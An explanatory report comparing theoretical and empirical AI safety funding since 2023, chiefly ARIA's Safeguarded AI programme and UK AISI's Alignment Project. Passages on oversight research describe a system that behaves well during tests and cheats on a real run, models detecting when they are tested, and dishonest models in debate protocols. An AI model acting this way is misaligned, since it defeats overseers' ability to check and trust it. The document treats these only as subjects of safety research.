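# How Large Theoretical AI Safety Funding Since 2023 Is Beside Empirical Safety Spending

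## What the comparison measures and how the sums are made comparable

AI safety research is the technical study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Governments, philanthropic donors and the companies that build the most advanced systems all pay for it. The field began in the 2000s as philosophy and mathematics, when nobody had a powerful AI system to study, and from about 2017 its money and staff moved towards experiments on real models. Since 2023 governments and donors have again committed substantial sums to mathematical work. Comparing the sums can largely show whether this money reverses the earlier shift or only slightly offsets it. However, the sums that funders announce overlap, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as theory and whether a promise counts as spending.

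### Theoretical and empirical safety work

Theoretical safety work means research whose main product is a definition, theorem, proof method or formal model relevant to AI safety. Empirical safety work means research whose main product is a measurement of trained AI models or an experiment on them. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can do or tends to do) and safety training all count as empirical.

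The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published an example of each in 2025, both listed on UK AISI's research blog. The theoretical one concerns debate, a scheme in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not settle it alone. A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest model can break a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the faulty one. In the team's variant, prover-estimator debate, one model breaks the claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without far more computing power than its opponent. The result is a protocol with a proof that a reader can check without training any model.

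The empirical example is inoculation prompting, where the product is a measurement. Researchers take training data that would teach a model a bad habit, add an instruction that explicitly asks for the habit, and train the model on the result. They then remove the instruction and measure how often the habit appears. It can appear less often than after ordinary training on the same data.

Since one team does both theoretical and empirical work, spending has to be sorted by what the work produces rather than by institution, and the sorting will still be rough. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice charity, treats theoretical and empirical work as ends of a spectrum. The Shallow Review, a survey of the field, defines its "Theory" category as work that aims at a principled scientific understanding of AI systems, which would include a good deal of experimental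 work. Totals for "theory" from different sources therefore seldom match.

### The empirical turn

The empirical turn is the shift of alignment money and researchers from theory to experiments on trained models, from about 2017 onwards. (Alignment is the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, had worked since 2013 on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason and decide. In 2016 the donor Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, had its technical advisers and eight academics review that work. Open Philanthropy reported that the advisers largely agreed it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after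 considering $1.5 million a year for two years. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy (2017) describes as general support, not as money for safety research alone. MIRI was also changing course. Its *2017 in review* (2018) describes new projects that relied much more on programming and experiment and were easier to hire for. By 2024, policy and communications had become its top priority (MIRI, 2024). *What just happened?*, a critical history of these years, calls the wider change a "partial paradigm shift" and traces much of it to the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that alignment methods should fit AI built without any new insight into intelligence.

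### Counting rules

Committed money is what a funder announces for a programme, awarded money is what it assigns to named recipients, and spent money is what it pays out. Announcements don't keep these categories distinct. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives £27 million as the total funding available to the Alignment Project, the institute's grant fund, while the fund's website, also from UK AISI, gives over £27 million as the sum awarded in the first round. Both may be true, but available money has not necessarily been awarded. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the launch announcement of a new alignment organisation focused on theory, sets a first fundraising target of $100–150 million, which is counted here as zero until donors commit money.

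Even money that a donor has paid out may go unspent for a while. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017 but spent just under $2.1 million. Where a funder publishes only a commitment, the figure is best read as an upper limit on what researchers have received so far.

An annualised sum is a multi-year commitment divided by the number of years it covers. Without this step, a five-year programme looks five times as large as a one-year budget with the same annual spending. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a renewed grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and MIRI's accounts for 2017 show a payment of exactly that amount. One should not generally expect such a close match, because new programmes usually start slowly, so an even split overstates spending in the first year and understates it in later years.

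The narrow count includes only money for theoretical safety work as defined above. The broad count also includes tools, applications and mixed programmes built on a formal or mathematical approach, such as software for formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or system meets a written specification). Both counts are needed because some grants fund theory and experiment together. For example, under an Alignment Project grant, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the theory of an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will also run experiments to test it at scale and see whether it helps to steer training. The whole grant belongs in the broad count, but only part of it belongs in the narrow one. Funders rarely publish how much of a grant goes to theory,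 so most narrow counts are ranges estimated from project descriptions.

The way grants are sorted can greatly change the total, as two estimates of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2024 show. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written in October of that year, put the total at $28 million, with 68% for evaluations and benchmarks. Its author sorted most grants by name alone and warned of errors. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, put technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million for the same year. The treatment of evaluations probably explains most of the gap. This report counts evaluations as empirical safety work.

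All totals are in US dollars, with pounds converted at $1.34. That rate follows from OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a grant of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and gives its value as about £5.6 million. Transformer used nearly the same rate in July 2025, when it converted £15 million to $20 million and £59 million to $79 million. Using one rate for every year keeps currency movements from looking like changes in funding. It introduces an error of perhaps a few per cent, which is small beside the uncertainty about which work counts as theory.

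Double counting, or adding the same money twice, is easy because everyone involved in a grant has reason to announce it. The Alignment Project's £27 million already includes OpenAI's $7.5 million and the contribution that CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research institute, announced separately. On the empirical side, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) commitments from donors that include Coefficient Giving, whose own total already includes its share. A single grant round can also appear under two names with different amounts. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists an April 2022 round in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* at $16.6 million, a figure revised in May 2025. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title lists that round at $14.5 million, so merging the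 two databases without removing the duplicate would count it as about $31 million.

To avoid double counting, the combined total includes each sum once, at its latest published value. Each programme's own summary still shows its full size, whoever paid, and the overlap is subtracted only when the programmes are added together. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, similarly uses itemised grants to compare money by era and leaves out donors' totals and pledges.

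### The rules applied to an invented grant

Suppose a government commits £10 million over four years to a mixed programme. Theory makes up 30% of the work, and half the money comes from a donor whose giving is already in the total.

| | Pounds | Dollars at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | £10 million | $13.4 million |
| Period | four years | four years |
| Annualised sum | £2.5 million | $3.35 million |
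| Narrow count, per year | £0.75 million | $1.0 million |
| Broad count, per year | £2.5 million | $3.35 million |
| Added to the combined narrow total, per year | £0.375 million | $0.5 million |
| Added to the combined broad total, per year | £1.25 million | $1.68 million |

So a programme that newspapers would report as £10 million adds £375,000 a year to theory funding, less than 4% of the reported sum. That figure assumes the donor's half is split between theory and other work in the same proportion as the rest. If the donor's half pays only for experiments, all £3 million of theory funding is new money and the programme adds £750,000 a year. If the donor's half covers all the theory, the programme adds nothing. Funders of real programmes seldom disclose which case applies.

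Each case below ends with the first five entries of this table: headline sum, period, annualised sum, narrow count and broad count. If a funder pays mainly for experiments, both counts will be small or zero, and the rest of its safety money counts as empirical spending.

### Four tests for a reversal

People who disagree about whether a "reversal" is under way may only be using the word differently. Four tests distinguish its possible meanings.

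The most demanding test is theory's share of yearly spending, which theory passes if it receives more than half of the money for safety research on the narrow count. The trend test is easier, because theory passes if its share is rising from year to year, however small that share is. The new-money test counts only what funders have freshly committed in a given period, and theory passes if it receives more than half of that. The durability test applies when a programme's first funding period ends, and the programme passes if the same kind of work continues through a renewal, a second round or a successor.

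A funding stream can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose theory gets $5 million and experiments get $95 million in one year, and the next year theory gets $10 million and experiments get $140 million. Theory passes on trend because its share rises from 5% to 6.7%. It still fails on share, and it fails on new money because $45 million of the $50 million increase went to experiments. Theory can also pass on new money and fail on trend. Suppose it has $20 million of a $100 million total, a theory programme worth $15 million a year ends, and funders commit $10 million a year in new grants, $6 million of it for theory. Theory gets most of the new money, but its share falls from 20% to under 12%.

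Shares and absolute amounts can also change differently over longer periods. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, "foundations and strategy" falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the count barely changes, from about six of nine events to about five of 82 non-money events. These figures count events rather than dollars, the category includes forecasting and broad strategy as well as mathematics, and the dataset covers recent years far more thoroughly than early ones. Still, they suggest that the share fell mainly because experiments and governance grew, rather than because they displaced the older work. Theory funding could likewise rise steeply in dollars now while its share hardly changes.

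Durability needs a separate look because AI safety has lost funders suddenly before. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their money. Even a renewed grant may not sustain theoretical work. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI, the field's best-known theory group, in 2019 and raised it to $7.7 million in 2020. But MIRI describes its main effort in 2017–2020 as engineering-heavy, and in December 2020 its leadership judged that effort largely a failure. Because MIRI kept its funding after its main effort had moved away from theory, the durability test tracks the work rather than the recipient.

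## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a British research programme that aims to use mathematical proof to make AI systems safe for critical work. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that Parliament created to back research unlikely to happen otherwise. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years, more than twice the £27 million of UK AISI's Alignment Project. Only part of that money is for theory. ARIA's first call for theoretical work offered £3.5 million, about 6% of the total, and the agency has since cancelled the programme's largest planned grant and turned its applied work towards cybersecurity.

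### The gatekeeper design

David Dalrymple (known as davidad), the programme's first director, started from the problem that an advanced AI system may be very useful before anyone knows how to trust it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for a machine-learning organisation sets out his plan, which was to keep such a system inside a secure facility and have it produce something narrower, such as a controller that balances an electricity grid. The controller would come with a proof that it is safe in that job, and a "gatekeeper" AI would let it act only within agreed limits. ARIA compared the assurance it wanted with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It also hoped for large savings, since balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23.

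A proof of this kind needs a world model, a specification and a certificate. The world model is a mathematical description of the controller's surroundings and how they respond to its actions. For a power grid, it covers the weather, demand, faults and the flow of power. The specification states in the same formal language which outcomes are acceptable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The certificate is computer-checkable evidence that the controller meets the specification in the world the model describes.

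Suppose the operators of a grid want the chance of a blackout under a new controller to stay below one in a thousand. One type of certificate is a risk score V, a function that gives every state of the grid a number no lower than zero. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is at least 1 in every blackout state.
- From any other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.
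- V is at most 0.001 in the starting state.

The probability of ever reaching a blackout is therefore at most 0.001. If it were higher, the average score would eventually exceed its starting value, which the second condition rules out. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

Finding such a function by hand is infeasible for a large grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI system can search for one, for instance by training a second network to serve as V. Checking a candidate is much easier than finding it, because the checker examines single steps rather than every possible future. People therefore have to trust only the checker, which can be small, and not the AI that did the search.

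They also have to trust the world model. If a real grid can fail in a way that the model leaves out, a valid proof won't prevent a blackout. Ammann accepts that trust ultimately rests on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. Her design adds a backup controller and a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs. This is probably adequate for a grid, where engineers already have good models. It is much less clear that anyone could write a world model for a general-purpose assistant that talks to the public, and none of ARIA's examples (grids, clinical trials, supply chains) covers that case.

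### The original budget

In a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, ARIA divided the work into scaffolding, machine learning and applications. Scaffolding covered the languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The machine-learning teams would use advanced AI to help experts build the world models and to train controllers. The applications teams would test the results in critical infrastructure.

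Theory was the first part of the scaffolding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects has 22 entries, an average of about £160,000 each if ARIA awarded the full £3.5 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* archive of past calls, the teams share the task of defining the languages in which people, and later AI systems, will write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA wants a single definition about as long as a dissertation.

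This is hard because each existing language suits one kind of system. Differential equations describe continuous change and Markov processes describe chance, but a power grid combines both with on-off switches and perhaps a neural network. Ammann is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how parts combine into wholes, can accommodate all of these languages at once, and six of the 22 project titles mention categories. She compares the most ambitious version of this approach to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

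Vanessa Kosoy's project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, is closer than most of the others to the agent foundations work that MIRI used to fund. Learning theory provides bounds on how well an algorithm will do after a given amount of experience. The classical results tend to assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the algorithm considers, which can't hold for an agent far smaller than the world it lives in. In Kosoy's approach, a hypothesis may describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. This suits the programme because Ammann wants the new languages to cover situations where nobody can put a probability on what will happen.

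Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic*, concerns certificates like the risk score above. That score can show that a bad state is unlikely ever to occur. Temporal logic can express more complex requirements, such as that power returns after any fault and then stays on. A method for certifying those requirements would be a theoretical result by any definition, but a grid operator would need software to use it.

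The platform strand covered the software. Its budget was £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice from a public innovation network, and ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists the same budget. These teams turn the theory into working tools: a store for world models and proofs, a proof checker, and interfaces through which human experts can write and review specifications.

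A smaller strand covers social questions, such as who decides how much risk is acceptable. ARIA allocated £3.4 million to it, according to a second notice on Find a Tender, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the strand lists six teams. Most work on law, governance or public deliberation. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick applies social choice, the mathematical theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, and probably counts as theoretical safety work.

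University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA selected nine teams for the first phase of the applications strand. ARIA wanted them to disprove the claim that guaranteed-safe AI has no economic value beyond ordinary AI's, according to a copy of the call on Funds for Companies. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains run. ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and develop them into deployable products by the end of 2027.

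The largest item was a single machine-learning grant of £18 million. Subtracting the known sums from £59 million leaves £19.9 million, which had to cover both phases of the applications strand and some small grants for writing proposals.

| Part of the original plan | Planned sum | Share of £59 million |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | 5.9% |
| Platform | £14.2 million | 24.1% |
| Social strand | £3.4 million | 5.8% |
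| Main machine-learning grant | £18.0 million | 30.5% |
| Remainder, mostly applications | £19.9 million | 33.7% |

### The change of course

ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million in June 2025. It wanted one organisation to run the whole machine-learning agenda, and it excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit with a board devoted solely to the public good and pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid for a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing proposals.

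ARIA then called off the competition close to the 1 October deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a 28 November interview, Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models were all more capable than he had expected. The grant was supposed to develop abilities that the gatekeeper design needed, and he now thought many of them would soon arrive by default. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

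Dalrymple seems to have been right on the technical point. By May 2026 Ammann could cite a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. But the grant would also have paid for a new non-profit, which was to take over maintenance of the platform's code in 2027. Better commercial models do not replace a publicly minded organisation with its own board and strong security. Ammann's thesis lists the upkeep of the open-source tools after the programme ends as an unsolved question.

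Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications strand, which was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering powerful AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, that goal made sense as long as developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved wrong. ARIA let the nine first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. Around the same time, Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

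Ammann's May 2026 thesis moves the £18 million to tooling, the new name for the scaffolding strand. It also drops the original thesis's aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI that others deploy without gatekeepers. As a result, its main target for safety proofs has changed since 2024 from an AI controller's behaviour in the physical world to ordinary software, much of which AI now writes.

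### Verified software for cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cybersecurity call, dated 20 May, offered £20 million for formal verification of software that matters for security. ARIA reasons that an attacker who works only through a network needs an input that drives a program into a state its designers did not intend. A proof that the program can never leave its specified behaviour removes every such input, whereas a patch removes one. The argument excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical attacks. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

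Formal verification has worked before in demanding conditions. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, produced verified software that withstood attacks by experts when it ran on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle has always been labour, and verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years. ARIA expects AI to reduce this labour sharply. Its call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs in three languages for machine-checked programming. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

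Funded teams work in eight-week cycles. A "Blue Team" spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate "Red Team" spends a week trying to break it, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and picking a harder target. The programme uses Red Teams because a proof covers only what the specification mentions. Each successful break should reveal a wrong assumption, so this part of the programme is partly empirical, though the teams test software and seldom an AI model.

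ARIA planned to fund three to six Blue Teams at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each and one Red Team at £2–3 million. It has since announced eight projects worth £22 million in total, with goals that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. They average £2.75 million each, about 17 times the average theory grant. ARIA may fund more projects, since its *Funding* page still lists the £20 million call as open on a rolling basis. However, its *Safeguarded AI* funding page says the agency expects to support only a small number of further projects and may make no awards in a given round.

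Funding for theory, the platform and the social strand, plus the relocated £18 million and the £22 million for cybersecurity, adds up to £61.1 million, not counting any money for the nine application teams. That is more than the £59 million ARIA still says backs the programme. The most likely explanation is that some of the earlier calls awarded less than they offered.

### How much of the money pays for theory

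Under the original plan, the narrow count was £3.5 million, or about £4.1 million if Brill's project is counted at the average size of a social-strand grant. That is 6–7% of the programme. The count includes all 22 theory projects because each works towards a definition, a theorem or a proof method, and ARIA chose them for their use in making AI safe. Counting only theory about how AI agents learn and pursue goals would leave Kosoy's project and perhaps one or two more, totalling a few hundred thousand pounds.

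The change of course probably raised the narrow count, because it moved £18 million from machine learning to a strand that includes theory. Ammann does not say how much of that money goes to theory. If none does, the count stays at £3.5 million. If theory gets the same share as it had of the old scaffolding budget (£3.5 million of £21.1 million, or 17%), it gains about £3 million and the count rises to £6.5 million. If it gets twice that share, it gains £6 million, and adding Brill's project brings the count to about £10 million. The narrow count is therefore £3.5–10 million, or 6–17% of the programme.

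The lower half of that range seems more likely. Seven of the 22 theory projects, including Kosoy's, are already closed. Ammann says the tooling strand is fully funded, and the further call she is considering for 2027 would be for applications. Much of the new tooling agenda is also engineering, such as storage that lets many AI agents edit and check proofs in parallel.

ARIA also pays for some theory outside the programme. Another ARIA list includes active projects by Kosoy, now at the group CORAL, and Daniel Murfet of the research organisation Timaeus. Murfet works on singular learning theory, a geometric account of how neural networks learn. These projects appear to be opportunity seeds, which ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes as grants of up to an initial £500,000 outside the direct scope of the programmes. Together they would add at most about £1 million. The Alignment Project, which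 ARIA also supports, has a separate budget.

The broad count includes all £59 million, because every strand serves a formal approach. This was debatable in 2024, when nearly a third of the money was for machine learning; without that share, the count would have been £41 million. Since the programme changed course, the doubt is whether the cybersecurity work counts as AI safety. Verified code for phones and networks limits the damage that AI-assisted attackers can do, but mostly doesn't make AI systems behave better. Without the £22 million for cybersecurity, the broad count would be £37 million.

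The annual figures below are based on ARIA's stated period of four years. Ammann dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which is three and a half years. Using that period would raise each annual figure by about a seventh.

| | Pounds | Dollars at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | £59 million | $79.1 million |
| Period | four years | four years |
| Annualised sum | £14.8 million | $19.8 million |
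| Narrow count, per year | £0.9–2.5 million | $1.2–3.4 million |
| Broad count, per year | £14.8 million | $19.8 million |

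## The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute

The Alignment Project is a fund through which UK AISI and its partners pay outside researchers to work on alignment. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when UK AISI announced grants to 60 projects. It is smaller than ARIA's Safeguarded AI but probably pays for more theory each year, because applicants propose their own questions and don't have to contribute to a single design. UK AISI planned a second round for summer 2026 but later called it unlikely.

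### Who pays

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists the founding partners, which include public funders such as ARIA, CIFAR and UK Research and Innovation, the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private donors such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute were among those that joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the £12 million added to the fund at that point. CIFAR gave $1 million, presumably Canadian, or a little over £0.5 million. The announcements do not show how the remaining £21 million or so is divided between the British government and the other partners, so adding the programmes together may still double count some money included in those partners' own totals.

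OpenAI had no say in which projects won. Its money let the fund support more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can do conceptual and theoretical work just as well. It also wants some research to stay useful if today's dominant methods stop working as systems grow more capable. On this view, a company can fund theory elsewhere as a hedge while its own staff mostly do experiments.

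The £27 million probably excludes cloud credits. At the launch, the government listed up to £5 million of AWS credits separately from grants and venture capital. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of official answers to applicants, describes £15 million as available for research proposals and mentions a compute budget separately. If the total did include the credits, £22 million would be left for grants, and the average project would receive about £370,000 instead of £450,000. Excluding the credits slightly understates the fund's support for empirical work, since AWS offered them for control experiments and stress tests of models.

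Universities and non-profits received grants, while companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Some of the £27 million may therefore be investment that the funders hope to get back. The estimates below treat the full amount as grants.

### What the fund wanted researchers to study

Projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* breaks these two problems into questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The list starts with information theory, cryptography and computational complexity, continues through economics, game theory and learning theory, and ends with experiments on monitoring AI systems.

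This was a deliberate departure from most of the field's work. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI's introduction to the list, the institute focused on areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". An early forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the result "surprisingly theoretical / broad", but the official answers to applicants stated no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

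**Complexity theory** is the study of how much computation a problem requires, and alignment researchers use it to ask what a weak supervisor can reliably check. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a program that runs for a million steps, and the human judge has time to check only one step. The judge asks both systems for the state of the program after step 500,000. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. The judge repeats the question on the half that contains the disagreement, and after 20 rounds one step is left. The systems agree on that step's input but disagree on its output, so the judge can check it to see which system is wrong.

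A judge who can check one step can therefore settle a dispute about a million steps, provided one of the two systems is honest. The proof requires every step to have a definite correct answer, but most questions people would want to ask an advanced AI, such as whether a research plan is safe, do not break down into such steps. Much of the theory of debate, including the prover-estimator variant described earlier, is an attempt to get similar guarantees for these questions. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that debate and similar methods take up so much of the agenda because UK AISI's own researchers work on them.

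**Game theory** studies how agents act when the result depends on what others do. One of the funded projects, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, looks at "memory design". An operator can make an AI system forget, which an employer can't do with a worker. To take a simple example that isn't from their project, suppose an operator runs a system ten times, nine as tests and the last for real. A system that remembers its earlier runs can behave well nine times and cheat on the tenth. If the operator wipes its memory after each run, and the system has no other way to recognise a test, it has a nine-in-ten chance of being caught whenever it cheats. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the gain from one success is more than nine times the loss from being caught.

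The weak point is the assumption that the system can't recognise a test. Under another of the fund's grants, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study how well models can tell when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). If models can usually tell, wiping their memory will achieve little. So the fund's theoretical and empirical projects can depend on each other, even though they are counted separately.

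**Learning theory** can show which kinds of data a learner needs, as well as how much. Developers commonly train chatbots on human choices between pairs of answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer when they choose quickly, but only 30% would still prefer it after checking the facts. A developer can estimate the 60% figure to within about five percentage points from 400 quick choices, and to within one from 10,000, but can't learn the 30% figure from any number of them. That takes a different kind of data, and a theorem could specify which kind is enough. John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari of Stanford have a grant for a problem of this type. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the project as a study of what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences.

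Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the fund, argues on the AI Security Institute's website that provable guarantees are appropriate where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. As with ARIA's verified software, a proof rules out every attack within its assumptions, including those that nobody thought to test. The argument is strong for well-defined protocols like the million-step dispute, but weaker where the assumptions concern how real models behave, because researchers then need experiments to find out whether the proof applies.

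### How the 60 awards divide

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before outside experts and a board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners, about 7% of applicants, come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

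The selection criteria may have favoured experiments somewhat. A proposal had to pass all five criteria, including "actionability", which the institute explained as clear, tangible outputs relevant to real-world needs. A proof about a debate protocol can meet that standard fairly easily, but it would have been harder for the agent foundations work that MIRI used to do. However, the institute told applicants that it would not favour immediate impact over long-term effects.

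One can sort the awards by how much of each project would remain without its experiments. A project is theoretical if its main result would remain, empirical if almost nothing would, and mixed if it would lose one substantial part of its result but keep another.

Bergemann and Morris's project is theoretical by this rule because it would produce economic models whose validity wouldn't depend on tests on a trained system. Besides memory design, the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow.

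Van Roy's own project, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, is an even clearer case. He plans to formulate a general model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. The project's product is the model itself, although experiments might later show that it is wrong about real training.

Silverstein and Ganguli's project is part theory and part experiment. Their optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, treats training as the motion of a ball over a landscape in which height represents error. Many ordinary optimisers act like a ball with friction, which settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Without friction, the ball keeps moving, and physics gives a formula for how much time it spends in each region. The formula doesn't depend on experiments, but the project also includes planned tests.

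The same rule can be applied to three more projects, although with less confidence where the available description is short. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for work on designing human-AI interactions. The project's title and their field suggest that it is theoretical. The Tübingen project is empirical, and so is the fund's grant to the non-profit LawZero, which pays for building and training parts of an AI system.

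| Recipients | Planned product | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economic models of incentives and memory | Theoretical |
| Van Roy | Model of how training produces misalignment | Theoretical |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Account of the data needed to learn honest preferences | Theoretical |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Economic theory of human-AI interaction | Theoretical |
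| Silverstein and Ganguli | Theory of an optimiser, with tests at scale | Mixed |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Measurements of models' awareness of tests | Empirical |
| LawZero | Trained components of an AI system | Empirical |

Four of these seven projects are theoretical, but the fund has 60 projects. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share of theoretical projects could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The sample is not random, since UK AISI picked three of the projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio and the other four come from announcements by the recipients' institutions. The estimate for the whole fund therefore uses two assumed cases. The low case has 12 theoretical, 12 mixed and 36 empirical projects. The high case has 30 theoretical, 15 mixed and 15 empirical projects, which is close to the proportions in the table.

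### The second round

When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it had changed the notice on the fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*. The page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run further academic grant programmes. The notice does not name a successor or explain the change.

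The institute's two other grant schemes are older than the Alignment Project and have different aims, so they do not replace it. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how AI affects infrastructure and society. Some theoretical work might qualify for the Challenge Fund, but neither scheme has a list of mathematical topics comparable to the Alignment Project's.

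It is too early to apply the durability test, because the first grants are still running. The institute generally recommended projects of six to 24 months, and the Tübingen grant lasts two years, so some payments will continue until about early 2028. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. If every project lasted two years and began with the February announcement, recipients would have earned about £11 million of the £27 million by early December 2026. Still, a gap between rounds is a poor sign for theory in particular, because mathematicians and economists who entered the field for this fund may well return to their old subjects if nothing follows it.

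### The institute's own budget

Lack of money does not obviously explain the missing round. DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department, planned £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. It described the later sums as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this covers, but if it is the three financial years from April 2027, the budget would rise to £100 million a year. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards.

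Most of the institute's work is empirical. The call for applications, as reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, defines the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. UK AISI lists testing leading systems before public release as its first activity, followed by advising policymakers, then conducting research in-house and funding it through grants. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to top models, which mainly theoretical work would hardly require.

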